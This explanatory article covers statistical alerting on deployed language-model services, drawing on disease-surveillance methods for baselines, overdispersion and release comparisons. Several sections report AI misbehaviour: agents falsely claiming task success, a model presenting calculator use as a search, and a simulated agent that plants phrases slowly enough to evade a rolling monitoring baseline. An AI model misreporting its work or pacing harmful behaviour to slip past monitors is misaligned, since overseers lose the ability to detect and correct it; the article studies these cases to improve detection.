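# Detecting emerging risk in deployed language-model systems without alerting on routine fluctuation

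## What is being monitored, and what an alert means

Companies that run chatbots, writing assistants and other systems built on large language models keep measuring them after release, because earlier testing covers only the situations that the testers set up, and a model can answer the same request in different ways. They mostly count conversations that an automatic detector marked as possibly harmful, requests that the model refused or the system blocked, and, where the model can send email or run code for its user, actions of a given kind. These counts go up and down every day. Most of the changes mean nothing, but a few come from a new danger, and somebody has to decide which ones to investigate.

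### From a conversation to an alert

A hypothetical general-purpose chat assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, about one per account. In one conversation, a user asks for a message that looks as if it came from a bank. The request goes to the model that writes the answer, and a copy goes to a detector, typically another language model used only to score text for one kind of harm. If the score passes a cut-off, the detector flags the conversation. A flag concerns only that conversation and is fairly weak evidence of harm, because the user may be a fraudster or may be writing a training course for bank staff.

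At the end of each day, a program adds up the flags. On this service the total is 2,000, or 0.2% of conversations. The program compares the total with a baseline, the value the team would expect for that day if nothing of concern had changed. If the gap is too large, the program sends an alert, a notice that someone should look at something now. The team's rule determines how large is too large, and two common rules are control limits and a running total called CUSUM. The person on duty opens some of the flagged conversations, checks which accounts and topics the extra flags came from, and decides whether anyone needs to act.

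A day with 2,000 flags can be routine, because a flag concerns a single case, while an alert on a measure concerns a change. A real change can appear in the total even when no single conversation looks remarkable. Some events are so serious that one is enough for an alert, so teams sort them into severity classes in advance and don't wait for a count to change.

Real pipelines have more branches than this. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs on its own traffic. Several detectors run at once during a conversation, and depending on what they find, the system can add instructions that steer the answer, stop the answer, or refer the case for a warning to the user or closure of the account. Separately, staff track how common particular harms are across all traffic and compare spikes in an account's activity with typical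 use. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside detectors as another way that cases are found.

### Choosing what to count

A team can count messages, conversations, accounts or agent runs (an agent run is all the steps a model takes on one task, such as booking a trip). On most real services this choice changes the number a good deal, although the invented service has nearly as many accounts as conversations.

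OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures describe the same problem, but a person one of whose fifty messages shows such signs counts fully towards the first figure, while only that one message counts towards the second. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the first figure into a number of people, calculating that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000. OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the first covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

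The unit being monitored also determines which harms a detector can pick up. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers, and a reviewer can't tell which from that request alone. They therefore have a model summarize each interaction, then summarize hundreds of those summaries together, usually for one user, and pass the worrying ones to a human reviewer. Warning signs can also be scattered across the messages of a long, otherwise ordinary chat, as OpenAI describes in its later work on self-harm and harm to others.

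Published enforcement figures mix different units. For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals, 1,700 successful appeals, and 5,005 pieces of content reported to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child-abuse material. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but the share of all bans that were mistaken may differ, because most banned users never appealed and those who did are not a random sample.

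The number of bans has also varied widely from one half-year to the next. Anthropic reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, after which the number more than doubled. The company published no explanation with the figures, and its stated grounds for enforcement also widened. The earlier pages mention only breaches of the Usage Policy, while the latest adds the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the rise reflects a change in what users did.

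### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 100 of the million daily conversations on the hypothetical service are harmful. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, whether or not the detector flags them, so here it is 0.01%. The detector flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and 1,910 harmless ones, for a total of 2,000.

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 90 out of 2,000, or 4.5%. At that precision, a reviewer has to open about 22 flagged conversations, on average, to find a harmful one.

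It is tempting to conclude that the detector is bad. In fact it wrongly flags only 1,910 of 999,900 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.191%. The trouble is that there are so many harmless conversations. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate; then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Holding *r* and *f* fixed and changing only *b* gives the following, per million conversations:

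| Base rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 955 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 1,719 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,891 | 82.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 1,908 | 32.0% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,910 | 4.5% |

Every row describes the same detector. The top row matters because test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and a detector that scores 99.8% on such a set can still send its reviewers a large number of wrong flags. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), therefore recomputes precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the text is harmful. Even 1% is a hundred times the base rate of the invented service. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same base rate as the invented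 service, and notes that a highly accurate test may still pick out more healthy people than sick ones.

The same is true of agent runs, though faults there can be much more common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a lightweight detector that flagged the most suspicious 5% of runs caught 51% of these false claims, compared with 6% for the strongest language-model judge tested. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, half of its flags were wrong, even though false claims were far more common than faults in the invented service. These figures imply that at least one run in twenty contained a false claim, about 500 times the invented service's base rate.

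A team can easily measure precision by reviewing a sample of its flags. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the total number of harmful conversations, which the example sets at 100 but the owner of a real service never knows. The ten that the detector missed are among 998,000 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would contain, on average, 0.1 harmful conversations. Sumers and colleagues call human review of unflagged traffic impractical at this scale, and it also raises privacy problems.

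### False alarms and missed changes

The errors discussed so far are about single cases, but alerting can also go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert sent when nothing of concern has changed or happened, and a missed change is a real change that triggers no alert.

Suppose the number of harmful conversations on the invented service doubles overnight, from 100 to 200. The detector flags 180 of them and still wrongly flags about 1,910 harmless ones, so the day's total rises by only 4.5%, to 2,090. To detect this, a team has to set its alarm below 90 extra flags. But the service also gets 90 extra flags if the false-positive rate rises from 0.191% to 0.200%, which could happen because harmless users took up a new subject. An alarm set at 50 extra flags goes off in both cases, and one set at 300 goes off in neither. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real increases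 in harm, and the total alone can't distinguish the two cases.

However, better measures can reduce both errors at once. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a method for detecting changes in the data reaching a safety detector. Each of 800 test streams contained a shift and was paired with a control stream without one. The method raised an alarm after the shift in 91.5% of the test streams and a false alarm in 45 of the 800 controls (5.6%). Results varied by safety detector. The method caught 91.5% of shifts and gave false alarms in 2.0% of controls with a detector called Text-Moderation, compared with 87.0% and 9.5% with one built on the DeBERTa model. The second result is worse on both measures, so the difference is not a trade-off between caution and sensitivity. The test used equal numbers of shifts and controls, but a real service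 has many quiet days for each day with a real change, so a smaller share of its alerts will be genuine than these percentages suggest.

The best alerting rule depends on what each kind of error costs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) simulates a company whose model drafts replies to customers and, in 2% of queries, confuses the people involved, so that the draft may address the wrong person. Two monitors can hold a draft back for a senior agent to check. In such a cost model, the expected cost of a query is usually the chance of an error times the share of errors missed times the cost of a miss, plus the matching product for correct drafts held back needlessly. With errors in 20% of queries, holding a draft whenever either monitor fired was cheapest; for very rare errors, the paper favours a single monitor with a high threshold. This fits the table above. The paper also claims that requiring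 both monitors to fire becomes the better rule as misses become relatively more expensive, which is harder to accept because the formula implies the reverse.

### A real change that is no danger

An alert can reflect a real change without indicating a new danger. Emerging risk means a new or growing source of harm. People may have found a harmful use for the system, an existing harmful use may be spreading, or the system itself may have begun to cause damage. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* listed cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons work and biological research among the uses that Anthropic said it had found and shut down. Emerging risks may not fit any category that a detector covers. Sumers and colleagues had told the model in their system to report anything overtly harmful, so the system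 flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives even though their written list of harms did not explicitly cover them. Anthropic (2025) describes its threat investigators as a safety net for what the standard detectors miss.

Drift is a gradual change in the traffic or in the system's behaviour that changes the numbers without any new source of harm. For example, more users may begin to write in a language that the detector handles badly. An outage is a failure of the machinery. If the detector stops working for half a day, the invented service records about 1,000 flags instead of the expected 2,000, which can be mistaken for an improvement, so the first check should be how many conversations the detector scanned. An ordinary quality fault is a failure of the product to do its job well, such as an agent claiming to have changed a booking when it hasn't. Customers will complain and the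 product team should fix it, but a safety team that is alerted to every such fault will soon stop responding.

These categories overlap, because the same fault can matter more in one task than in another. An agent's false claim of success is a nuisance if it was booking a hotel, but a security problem if it was supposed to revoke a stolen password.

### What NIST found about current practice

Rao, Keller and colleagues make similar distinctions in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They divide monitoring into six categories. Misuse falls under security, outages under operations, and drift and most quality faults under functionality. The other three categories are human factors, compliance and large-scale impacts.

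The study draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. The reported total is over 250, though these figures add up to 216. The study also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following the citations. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes.

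The study's best-supported finding is that the field has no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Several participants said so, and the same complaint recurs in the papers. Participants also asked for baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and the study lists both as gaps. To explain why recall is hard to measure, the study cites earlier work which found that correct labels for live traffic are often late, expensive or missing.

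Two other findings about alerts have much less evidence to support them. One participant said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. The literature that Rao and colleagues cite alongside this remark is mostly about models that give varying answers, which is a different problem from error in a daily count. Another participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Both complaints are plausible, but Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not survey practice, so their work doesn't show how many teams have an alarm and no agreed next step.

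## The baseline: traffic, seasons, promotions and the mix of users

Suppose the invented service, which averages 2,000 flags a day, gets 2,200 on an ordinary weekday and 1,500 on an ordinary Saturday or Sunday. A team that compares every day with the average will find every weekend unusually quiet, and will see nothing odd in a Sunday with 2,000 flags, a third more than usual for a Sunday. A baseline therefore has to be a forecast for a particular day or hour, using only what the team knew beforehand.

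Public-health agencies have worked on the same problem for decades, because they have to distinguish the start of an outbreak from ordinary weekly counts of disease. *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks* (Unkel, Farrington and colleagues, 2011) describes many of the agencies' methods as extensions of an older kind of control chart, which compares each measurement with a constant mean. In disease surveillance the mean changes over time, and statisticians have to estimate it from past counts that contain outbreaks of their own. Both complications also apply to flags.

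### Counts and rates

If traffic grows by 10% and nothing else changes, the service gets 2,200 flags instead of 2,000. Dividing flags by the number of conversations scanned removes this effect, if the service has recorded that number. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2016) gives an example from disease surveillance where the equivalent number was missing. Reported campylobacter infections in Germany rose in 2011 during an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, probably because laboratories were testing more people for all kinds of gut infection rather than because campylobacter had spread. The German system recorded only positive tests, so no one could calculate the share of tests that were positive.

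A rate can mislead too. Suppose a promotion brings the service 250,000 extra conversations in one day, and the detector flags only 0.1% of them, half the usual rate. The day's total is then 2,250 flags in 1,250,000 conversations, or 0.18%. If a misuse campaign adds another 250 flags that day, the rate returns to its usual 0.20%, and a team that looks only at the rate will notice nothing unusual.

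English health officials had a similar problem in March 2021. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produced daily COVID-19 alerts for 316 local authorities. Its model originally compared positive tests with the number of people tested. When secondary-school pupils began regular testing, the number of tests jumped and the positive share fell, because most of the extra results were negative. About a week later, testing dropped back, the positive share rose, and the system rated more areas red. The team concluded that the changes in testing were producing false swings, so it removed the number of tests from the model. This changed the rating of the paper's example area from red to green.

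That was a reasonable choice for officials who cared mainly about the number of cases, but it left the system open to the German problem. A monitoring team can track the count, the rate and the number of conversations together. When the count and the rate change by different proportions, traffic has changed, and the team needs to find out which users account for the change.

### How much noise to expect

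A forecast of 2,000 flags is of little use unless the team knows how far an ordinary day's total can be from it. If every conversation had the same small chance of a flag, independently of the others, the variance of the daily total would be about equal to its mean, so the standard deviation would be about 45 (the square root of 2,000). A band of three standard deviations (a "3-sigma" band) would extend 134 flags, or about 7%, above and below the forecast.

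But flags are rarely independent. A news story about a poisoning prompts thousands of people to ask about the same poison. Someone posts a trick for getting around the model's refusals and hundreds of readers try it, or a developer's program sends nearly identical text all afternoon. Many flags on such days share one cause, so daily totals vary more than they would if flags were independent, which is called overdispersion.

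If the variance is nine times the mean, the standard deviation is √(9 × 2,000), or about 134, and the 3-sigma band widens to about 402 flags, or 20%, either side of the baseline. A team that wrongly assumed independence would set its limits 134 flags from the baseline, which is only one true standard deviation, so about a third of ordinary days would fall outside them.

It doesn't take much to produce a ninefold variance. If the underlying flag rate varies from day to day by a fraction *c* of its usual value, then for a mean count *m*

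variance = *m* + *c*²*m*².

With *m* = 2,000 and *c* = 6.3%, the variance is about 18,000, or nine times the mean. For a rare category with 50 flags a day, the same *c* gives a variance of about 60, or 1.2 times the mean. So a team can't apply the overdispersion factor it measures on the total to every small category.

Disease data show the same pattern. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, analysed twenty years of laboratory reports on 3,303 types of organism. The variance was larger than the mean for 59% of the organisms they modelled, and the ratio of variance to mean tended to be higher for the common ones. Of the 1,001 overdispersed organisms they examined more closely, 535 had a variance that grew significantly faster than in proportion to the mean, as the formula above predicts.

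They attribute most of the extra variation to cases that occur in clusters, but reporting added some too. Some laboratories saved up results and sent them in batches, so counts by report date were often noisier than counts by sample date. A monitoring team whose detector falls behind and then works through a backlog will have the same problem, unless the team dates each flag by the date of the conversation.

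A team can use past forecasts to estimate the overdispersion in its own daily flag counts, which is the factor by which their variance exceeds the mean. For each day, it squares the difference between the actual and forecast counts and divides by the forecast. A day with 2,340 flags against a forecast of 2,200 gives 140² / 2,200, or about 8.9. The average over many ordinary days is the estimate. A poor forecast inflates the estimate, because the variation it misses counts as noise.

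### Building a seasonal baseline

A common approach is to multiply an average level by a factor for each thing that predictably changes it. Statisticians usually fit these factors together as a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of the expected count is a sum of terms. Unkel and colleagues mention such a model for daily health data, with terms for the day of the week, the month, holidays and a steady trend.

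A baseline usually starts with the day of the week, because a few weeks of data are enough to estimate its effect. The factor on the invented service is 1.10 for weekdays and 0.75 for weekends. An hourly baseline also needs an hour-of-day profile, preferably one for weekdays and another for weekends. An average hour has only 83 flags, so a 3-sigma band extends 33% on either side of the baseline even if flags are independent. Hourly monitoring can therefore catch a large jump early, but it will miss a modest one that would stand out in a daily total.

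Holidays are harder because they are rare. Laboratory reports in England and Wales fell every year around Christmas, and Enki and colleagues excluded those weeks when they studied how the variance relates to the mean. Salmon and colleagues instead gave the last two weeks and the first two weeks of the year their own terms in one of their models. A three-year-old chat service has data from only three Christmases, each with a different number of users, so its holiday factor is uncertain and the band should be wider on those days. School terms matter wherever many users are students. Their dates differ between countries, so a service with users in several countries needs a calendar for each.

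*An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, 2012) recommends always including a trend in the baseline model. The English disease-surveillance system originally included one only when it was statistically significant, so the trend could enter the model one week and drop out the next, moving the forecast although the data had hardly changed. Forecasts that extend a trend quickly become less accurate the further ahead they go. In the COVID-19 system, the typical error was about 40 cases a day for a forecast one day ahead and 103 for one fourteen days ahead, when an average area had 216 cases a day.

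To account for promotions, the team needs the marketing department's calendar and an estimate of the extra traffic based on earlier promotions. If the team instead fits a "promotion" factor to the day it is checking, the factor will account for whatever happened that day, including any misuse, and there can be no alert. Releases and detector updates can also shift the baseline level overnight.

A hypothetical public holiday on a Monday shows how the factors combine. The long-run average is 2,000 flags a day, the weekday factor is 1.10, growth over the past month has added 2%, and earlier public holidays had about 80% of the normal number of flags. The baseline is 2,000 × 1.10 × 1.02 × 0.80, or about 1,795. If 2,000 flags arrive, the day is 11% above its baseline even though it equals the long-run average. If the variance is nine times the mean, that excess is 1.6 standard deviations, which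 is not unusual enough for an alert.

### The Farrington method

The past data a team uses to estimate these factors may contain incidents. Suppose the baseline for next Tuesday is the mean of the last ten Tuesdays, nine with 2,200 flags and one with 3,400 because of a misuse campaign. The old campaign raises the baseline from 2,200 to 2,320, which makes a new campaign harder to detect.

Salmon and colleagues applied a simple method to German salmonella data, setting the alarm limit from the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven weeks. The method detected a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts, but the outbreak then entered the seven-week window and raised the limit so much that it would have missed a smaller outbreak soon afterwards.

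The best-known solution is that of Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*. The health authorities of England and Wales used it for more than twenty years to check weekly reports on thousands of organisms. For each organism, the original version works as follows:

1. Take the seven weeks centred on the current date in each of the past five years, so that winter weeks are compared only with winter weeks.
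2. Fit a baseline to these 35 counts, with a trend if there is evidence of one. The variance is the mean times a factor that the program estimates from the data and never sets below 1.
3. Find past weeks that were far above the fitted baseline, give them less weight, and fit the baseline again.
4. Forecast the current week, and calculate an upper limit that an ordinary count would rarely exceed.
5. Divide the excess over the forecast by the distance from the forecast to the limit. Staff receive a list of the organisms that score 1 or more, with the highest scores at the top.

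The third step uses a standardized residual, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between a past count and its fitted value. Once the residual passes a cut-off, the count's weight is inversely proportional to the square of the residual. In the ten-Tuesday example, the day with 3,400 flags has a residual of about 7, so it gets about one-fiftieth of the normal weight, and refitting lowers the baseline from 2,320 to about 2,203.

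Deleting all the high counts would be easier, but it would make the baseline too low, because some of them are due to chance. Ordinary days would then set off alarms. Unkel and colleagues note that reducing the weights makes the upward bias smaller but does not eliminate it.

The original method gave less weight to weeks with residuals above 1, but this cut-off was too low. If residuals follow a normal distribution, about 16% of ordinary weeks exceed it, and reducing their weight makes the data look lower and less variable than they are. Noufaily and colleagues found that the method raised too many false alarms, partly for this reason and partly because it used so few weeks. The revised method has a cut-off of about 2.58. It uses every week of the year, with a factor for each of ten seasonal periods, and leaves the most recent 26 weeks out of the baseline so that an outbreak already under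 way can't raise the forecast.

Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested the original method against two revised versions. Nobody knows exactly when real outbreaks began and ended, so they split each disease's history into an ordinary series and a series of outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added the two together again. They then knew where the outbreaks were. The results cover 959 diseases:

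| Version | Ordinary weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.63% | 57% |
| Revised, quasi-Poisson limit | 0.87% | 53% |
| Revised, negative binomial limit | 0.76% | 51% |

The revised versions differ only in the probability distribution they use for the upper limit. Each roughly halved the false alarms across the 959 diseases, from about 16 a week to 7 or 8, but missed a few more outbreaks. They also took longer to detect outbreaks that lasted eleven weeks or more, averaging over 2.4 weeks compared with 1.3 for the original. All three versions found only about half of the one-week outbreaks, but more than 80% of those that lasted seven weeks or longer.

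The false-alarm rates are probably too favourable. To create the ordinary series, Enki and colleagues (2016) replaced nearly every count that was more than two standard deviations above expectation. Some of those counts must have been high by chance, and real traffic includes such peaks. Farrington's method also did less well in a hospital study, *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, which compared six algorithms. It detected all seven sporadic outbreaks, but where infections were always present, it accounted for six of the nine cases in which an algorithm raised too many false alarms.

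A team that runs a language-model service can handle past incidents the way this method does, even without five years of data. For COVID-19, Simms and colleagues fitted a trend and seven weekday factors to 42 days of counts, leaving out the latest 14 days and keeping the rule that reduces the weight of past peaks. Six weeks is too short to estimate the effects of Christmas or school holidays, so a language-model team would have to add those from a calendar.

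### When the mix of users changes

Even a good seasonal forecast can fail if different kinds of users have different flag rates. Suppose 80% of the invented service's conversations come from consumers and 20% from developers, who often ask about code and security. The detector flags 0.1% of consumers' conversations and 0.6% of developers'. Per million conversations, that makes 800 flags from consumers and 1,200 from developers, or 2,000 in total.

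Now a promotion aimed at developers changes the shares to 70% consumers and 30% developers. The overall flag rate rises from 0.20% to 0.25%, or from 2,000 to 2,500 flags per million conversations, although neither group has changed its behaviour. The increase of 500 is outside even the wide 3-sigma band of 402. If the promotion adds developers without driving any consumers away, the raw count rises further. The 800,000 consumer conversations and about 343,000 developer conversations then produce 2,857 flags, 43% more than usual.

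A shift in the mix of users can also hide a real change. Suppose the flag rate among developers rises by 25%, from 0.6% to 0.75% of their conversations, while consumers grow to 85% of traffic. The total is then 1,975 flags per million conversations, slightly below normal.

To separate the two effects, the team multiplies each group's usual flag rate by its current traffic and adds up the results. This gives the count that it should expect from today's mix if nobody's behaviour has changed:

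| Consumers / developers | Developers' flag rate | Actual flags per million | Expected from the mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.60% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.60% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.75% | 2,300 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 85% / 15% | 0.75% | 1,975 | 1,750 | 225 |

If the variance is nine times the mean, the 225 extra flags in the last row are 1.8 standard deviations of the adjusted total. Among developers alone, the count is 1,125 against an expected 900, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations. One such day would still be inside a 3-sigma band, but the rise is easier to see among developers than in the total.

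The COVID-19 case may have the same explanation. Pupils who took routine tests were presumably less likely to be infected than people who sought a test because they felt ill, so the share of positive tests changed with the mix of people tested. Dividing by the total number of tests could not correct for that, but reporting each kind of test separately might have.

A team has to group users by something it knows before the detector runs, such as product, country, language or account age. If it groups them by how often the detector flags them, a change in behaviour will look like a change in the mix of users. The mix can also change within a broad group. For example, developers who arrive through a promotion may differ from existing ones, so it helps to track new accounts separately for the first few weeks.

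Finer groups, however, have smaller counts, so their baselines are less reliable. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* fits one model to many sites at once, so that each site's estimate draws partly on data from the others. In simulations with 50 companies, the model's false-alarm rate was closer to the intended 2.5% than the revised Farrington method's.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

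A team also has to decide which past period to use as its baseline. A fixed baseline always uses the same reference period. *Changes in Health Care Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Japanese health data, used the Farrington method with a fixed baseline that excluded data from after December 2019, so the pandemic could not affect the estimate of normal conditions. A rolling baseline uses a recent period, such as the last 28 days, and moves forward every day.

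In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared the two in a simulation. They gave five agents, all running on the same language model, separate databases of answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time. In every round, each agent asked another agent five questions and stored the answers. They summarized how the whole group's answers changed over time as a single number, and an alarm went off when that number left a band around its reference-period mean.

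When the reference period was fixed at rounds 100 to 300, the number drifted out of the band and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning new answers. The band moved with the drift when the reference period was always the latest 200 rounds, so the number mostly stayed inside it.

The researchers then made one agent harmful. From round 400, it sometimes gave a planted phrase instead of an answer, with a probability that rose to 75%. The rolling chart raised several alarms when the probability rose over 10 rounds. When the rise took 800 rounds, the chart's band moved with it, and the number again stayed mostly inside the band. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly during this gradual attack and ended up lower than after the sudden one.

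Helm and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times for each condition, using a simple rule instead of the language model to save money. The slow attack always caused fewer alarms than the faster one, and with a band of five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no attack. But in some simulations with 1,000 or more agents, a slow attack raised the alarm rate by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

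The same thing could happen to flags. Suppose harmful use raises the invented service's daily flag count by 5 each day, starting from 2,000, and the baseline is the mean of the previous 28 days. That mean lags the current level by 14.5 days on average, so the expected count is about 73 flags above the baseline, or roughly half a standard deviation. The chance of exceeding a 3-sigma limit stays below 1% on any given day. After 200 days the service gets 3,000 flags a day, 50% more than at the start. With the baseline fixed at 2,000, the expected count would have passed the limit of 2,402 after about 80 days.

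Reducing the weight of past peaks doesn't help, because no single day stands out. A trend term makes the problem worse, because the model fits the harmful rise and projects it forward. Leaving out recent data helps somewhat. If the 28-day window ends 28 days ago, the gap grows from 73 flags to about 213, but the forecast is less accurate because it has to reach further ahead.

Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough attack can get past a rolling baseline of the kind they studied. The proof assumes that ordinary values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, which they acknowledge was not true in their simulation. They also conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and still catch every slow attacker. They report no test of the fixed baseline against the slow attack. The fixed baseline would probably have raised alarms, but it was already raising them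 without an attacker, so the extra ones might have been hard to recognize.

A team can benefit from keeping both a rolling and a fixed baseline even if the conjecture isn't true in general. Helm and colleagues themselves advise against relying on a single chart. The team can use the rolling baseline for daily alerts, since it adjusts to growth and changing habits. The fixed baseline is better suited to a monthly review, where someone has to explain the gap between the two.

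On day 200 of the example, the rolling baseline is about 2,930 flags and the fixed one is still 2,000. Suppose traffic has grown to 900,000 conversations from consumers and 250,000 from developers. At the original flag rates, this traffic would produce 2,400 flags, so growth and the new mix explain 400 of the 1,000 flags above the fixed baseline. The reviewer has to account for the other 600 by reading a sample of flagged conversations and comparing it with a sample saved from the reference period.

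If the explanation is harmless, the team can choose a new reference period and record why. It should read a sample from the new period before adopting it, because any misuse already present in those weeks will count as normal in the fixed baseline.

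## Releases and detector changes

On the day the invented service moves everyone to a new model, its detector flags 2,600 conversations instead of the expected 2,000. The excess is well outside the band of 402 flags, so the team gets an alert. There are three possible explanations. The new model may be writing harmful answers that the old one refused to write. People may be using the service differently, perhaps because of a news story or because they want to try the new model's abilities. Or the team may have changed the detector, or the policy that defines what it should flag, in the same week, so that it now flags conversations it previously didn't.

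The right response to a rise in the daily total depends on the cause. A team might roll back a model that has become more harmful, but if the detector has become stricter, the team only needs to set a new baseline. Each cause can produce the same total, so the team has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart.

### Comparing versions on live traffic

The team can separate the effect of a release from other changes that day by running both versions at once. It randomly assigns each account to the old or the new model and compares their flag rates over the same hours. If the rate rises by 30% in both groups, the cause is something they share, such as a news story, a promotion or a new detector. If it rises only among accounts with the new model, the release is responsible.

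Assignment to a version has to be random, because volunteers who ask for early access probably differ from other users. Assigning by account also works better than assigning by conversation. With assignment by conversation, when one version refuses a request, the user can open a new conversation, reach the other version and try again, so each version's count depends partly on how the other behaves.

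Even a well-run comparison of live traffic between releases can't separate the model's behaviour from users' reactions to it. A model that writes better code will attract more questions about security, and some users will spend the first few days finding out what it refuses. To isolate the model's behaviour, the team has to run both releases on the same user messages.

### Replaying fixed prompts

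A replay test sends the same stored prompts to the old and new versions of the model. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of prompts whose type of outcome changes, for example from a refusal to an answer. Suppose the team replays 10,000 prompts, and the new model answers 300 that the old one refused and refuses 300 that the old one answered. The number of refusals hasn't changed, but 6% of the outcomes have, and a reviewer can read the 300 new answers. Some of those changes may be improvements. The measure also misses answers that get worse without changing type, so the team has to grade the content of answers separately.

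Some of the 600 outcomes would have changed without any release, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore run each prompt many times and compare how often each response appears. If the old model refuses a prompt in 90 of 100 runs and the new one in 60, the distance between them is 0.30. This method takes many runs, and a rare response may still never appear in the sample. A precaution that takes fewer runs is to replay the old model twice and count how many outcomes differ between the two replays.

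*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tested replay on its own traffic. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers froze the grading instructions and ran the same graders on real traffic after the release, so a change in the instructions couldn't explain any difference between the two sets of grades. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the work covered about 1.3 million conversations and that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

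The replay predicted the direction of large changes well. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, mostly because many rates hardly changed.

The replay badly underestimated one behavior, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. After the release it occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. To find out why such errors occurred, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the live system, such as how tools behaved, rather than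 from changes in what users asked. Without those environment differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A monitoring team should replay both models in the same environment and compare the replays with each other. If it compares a replay of the new model with the old model's live count, it may mistake a fault in the replay for a change in the model. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

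### Converting between detectors

When the detector changes, the team can run the old and new detectors on the same random sample of, say, 100,000 conversations. Suppose the old detector flags 200 and the new one flags 260, including 180 that both flag. The conversion factor is 260/200, or 1.30. Multiplying the old baseline of 2,000 by this factor gives 2,600, which would fully explain the jump described at the start of this section.

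The factor is itself an estimate. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ flags from the two detectors and *d* conversations that only one of them flags, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

√(*d* / (*n*₁*n*₂)).

Here *d* is 100, so the standard error is about 0.044 and the 95% interval is about 1.19 to 1.42. If the team had run each detector on a different sample of the same size, the interval would have been about twice as wide, from 1.08 to 1.56. Running both detectors on a whole day's traffic, with the same pattern of agreement, would narrow the original interval to between 1.27 and 1.34.

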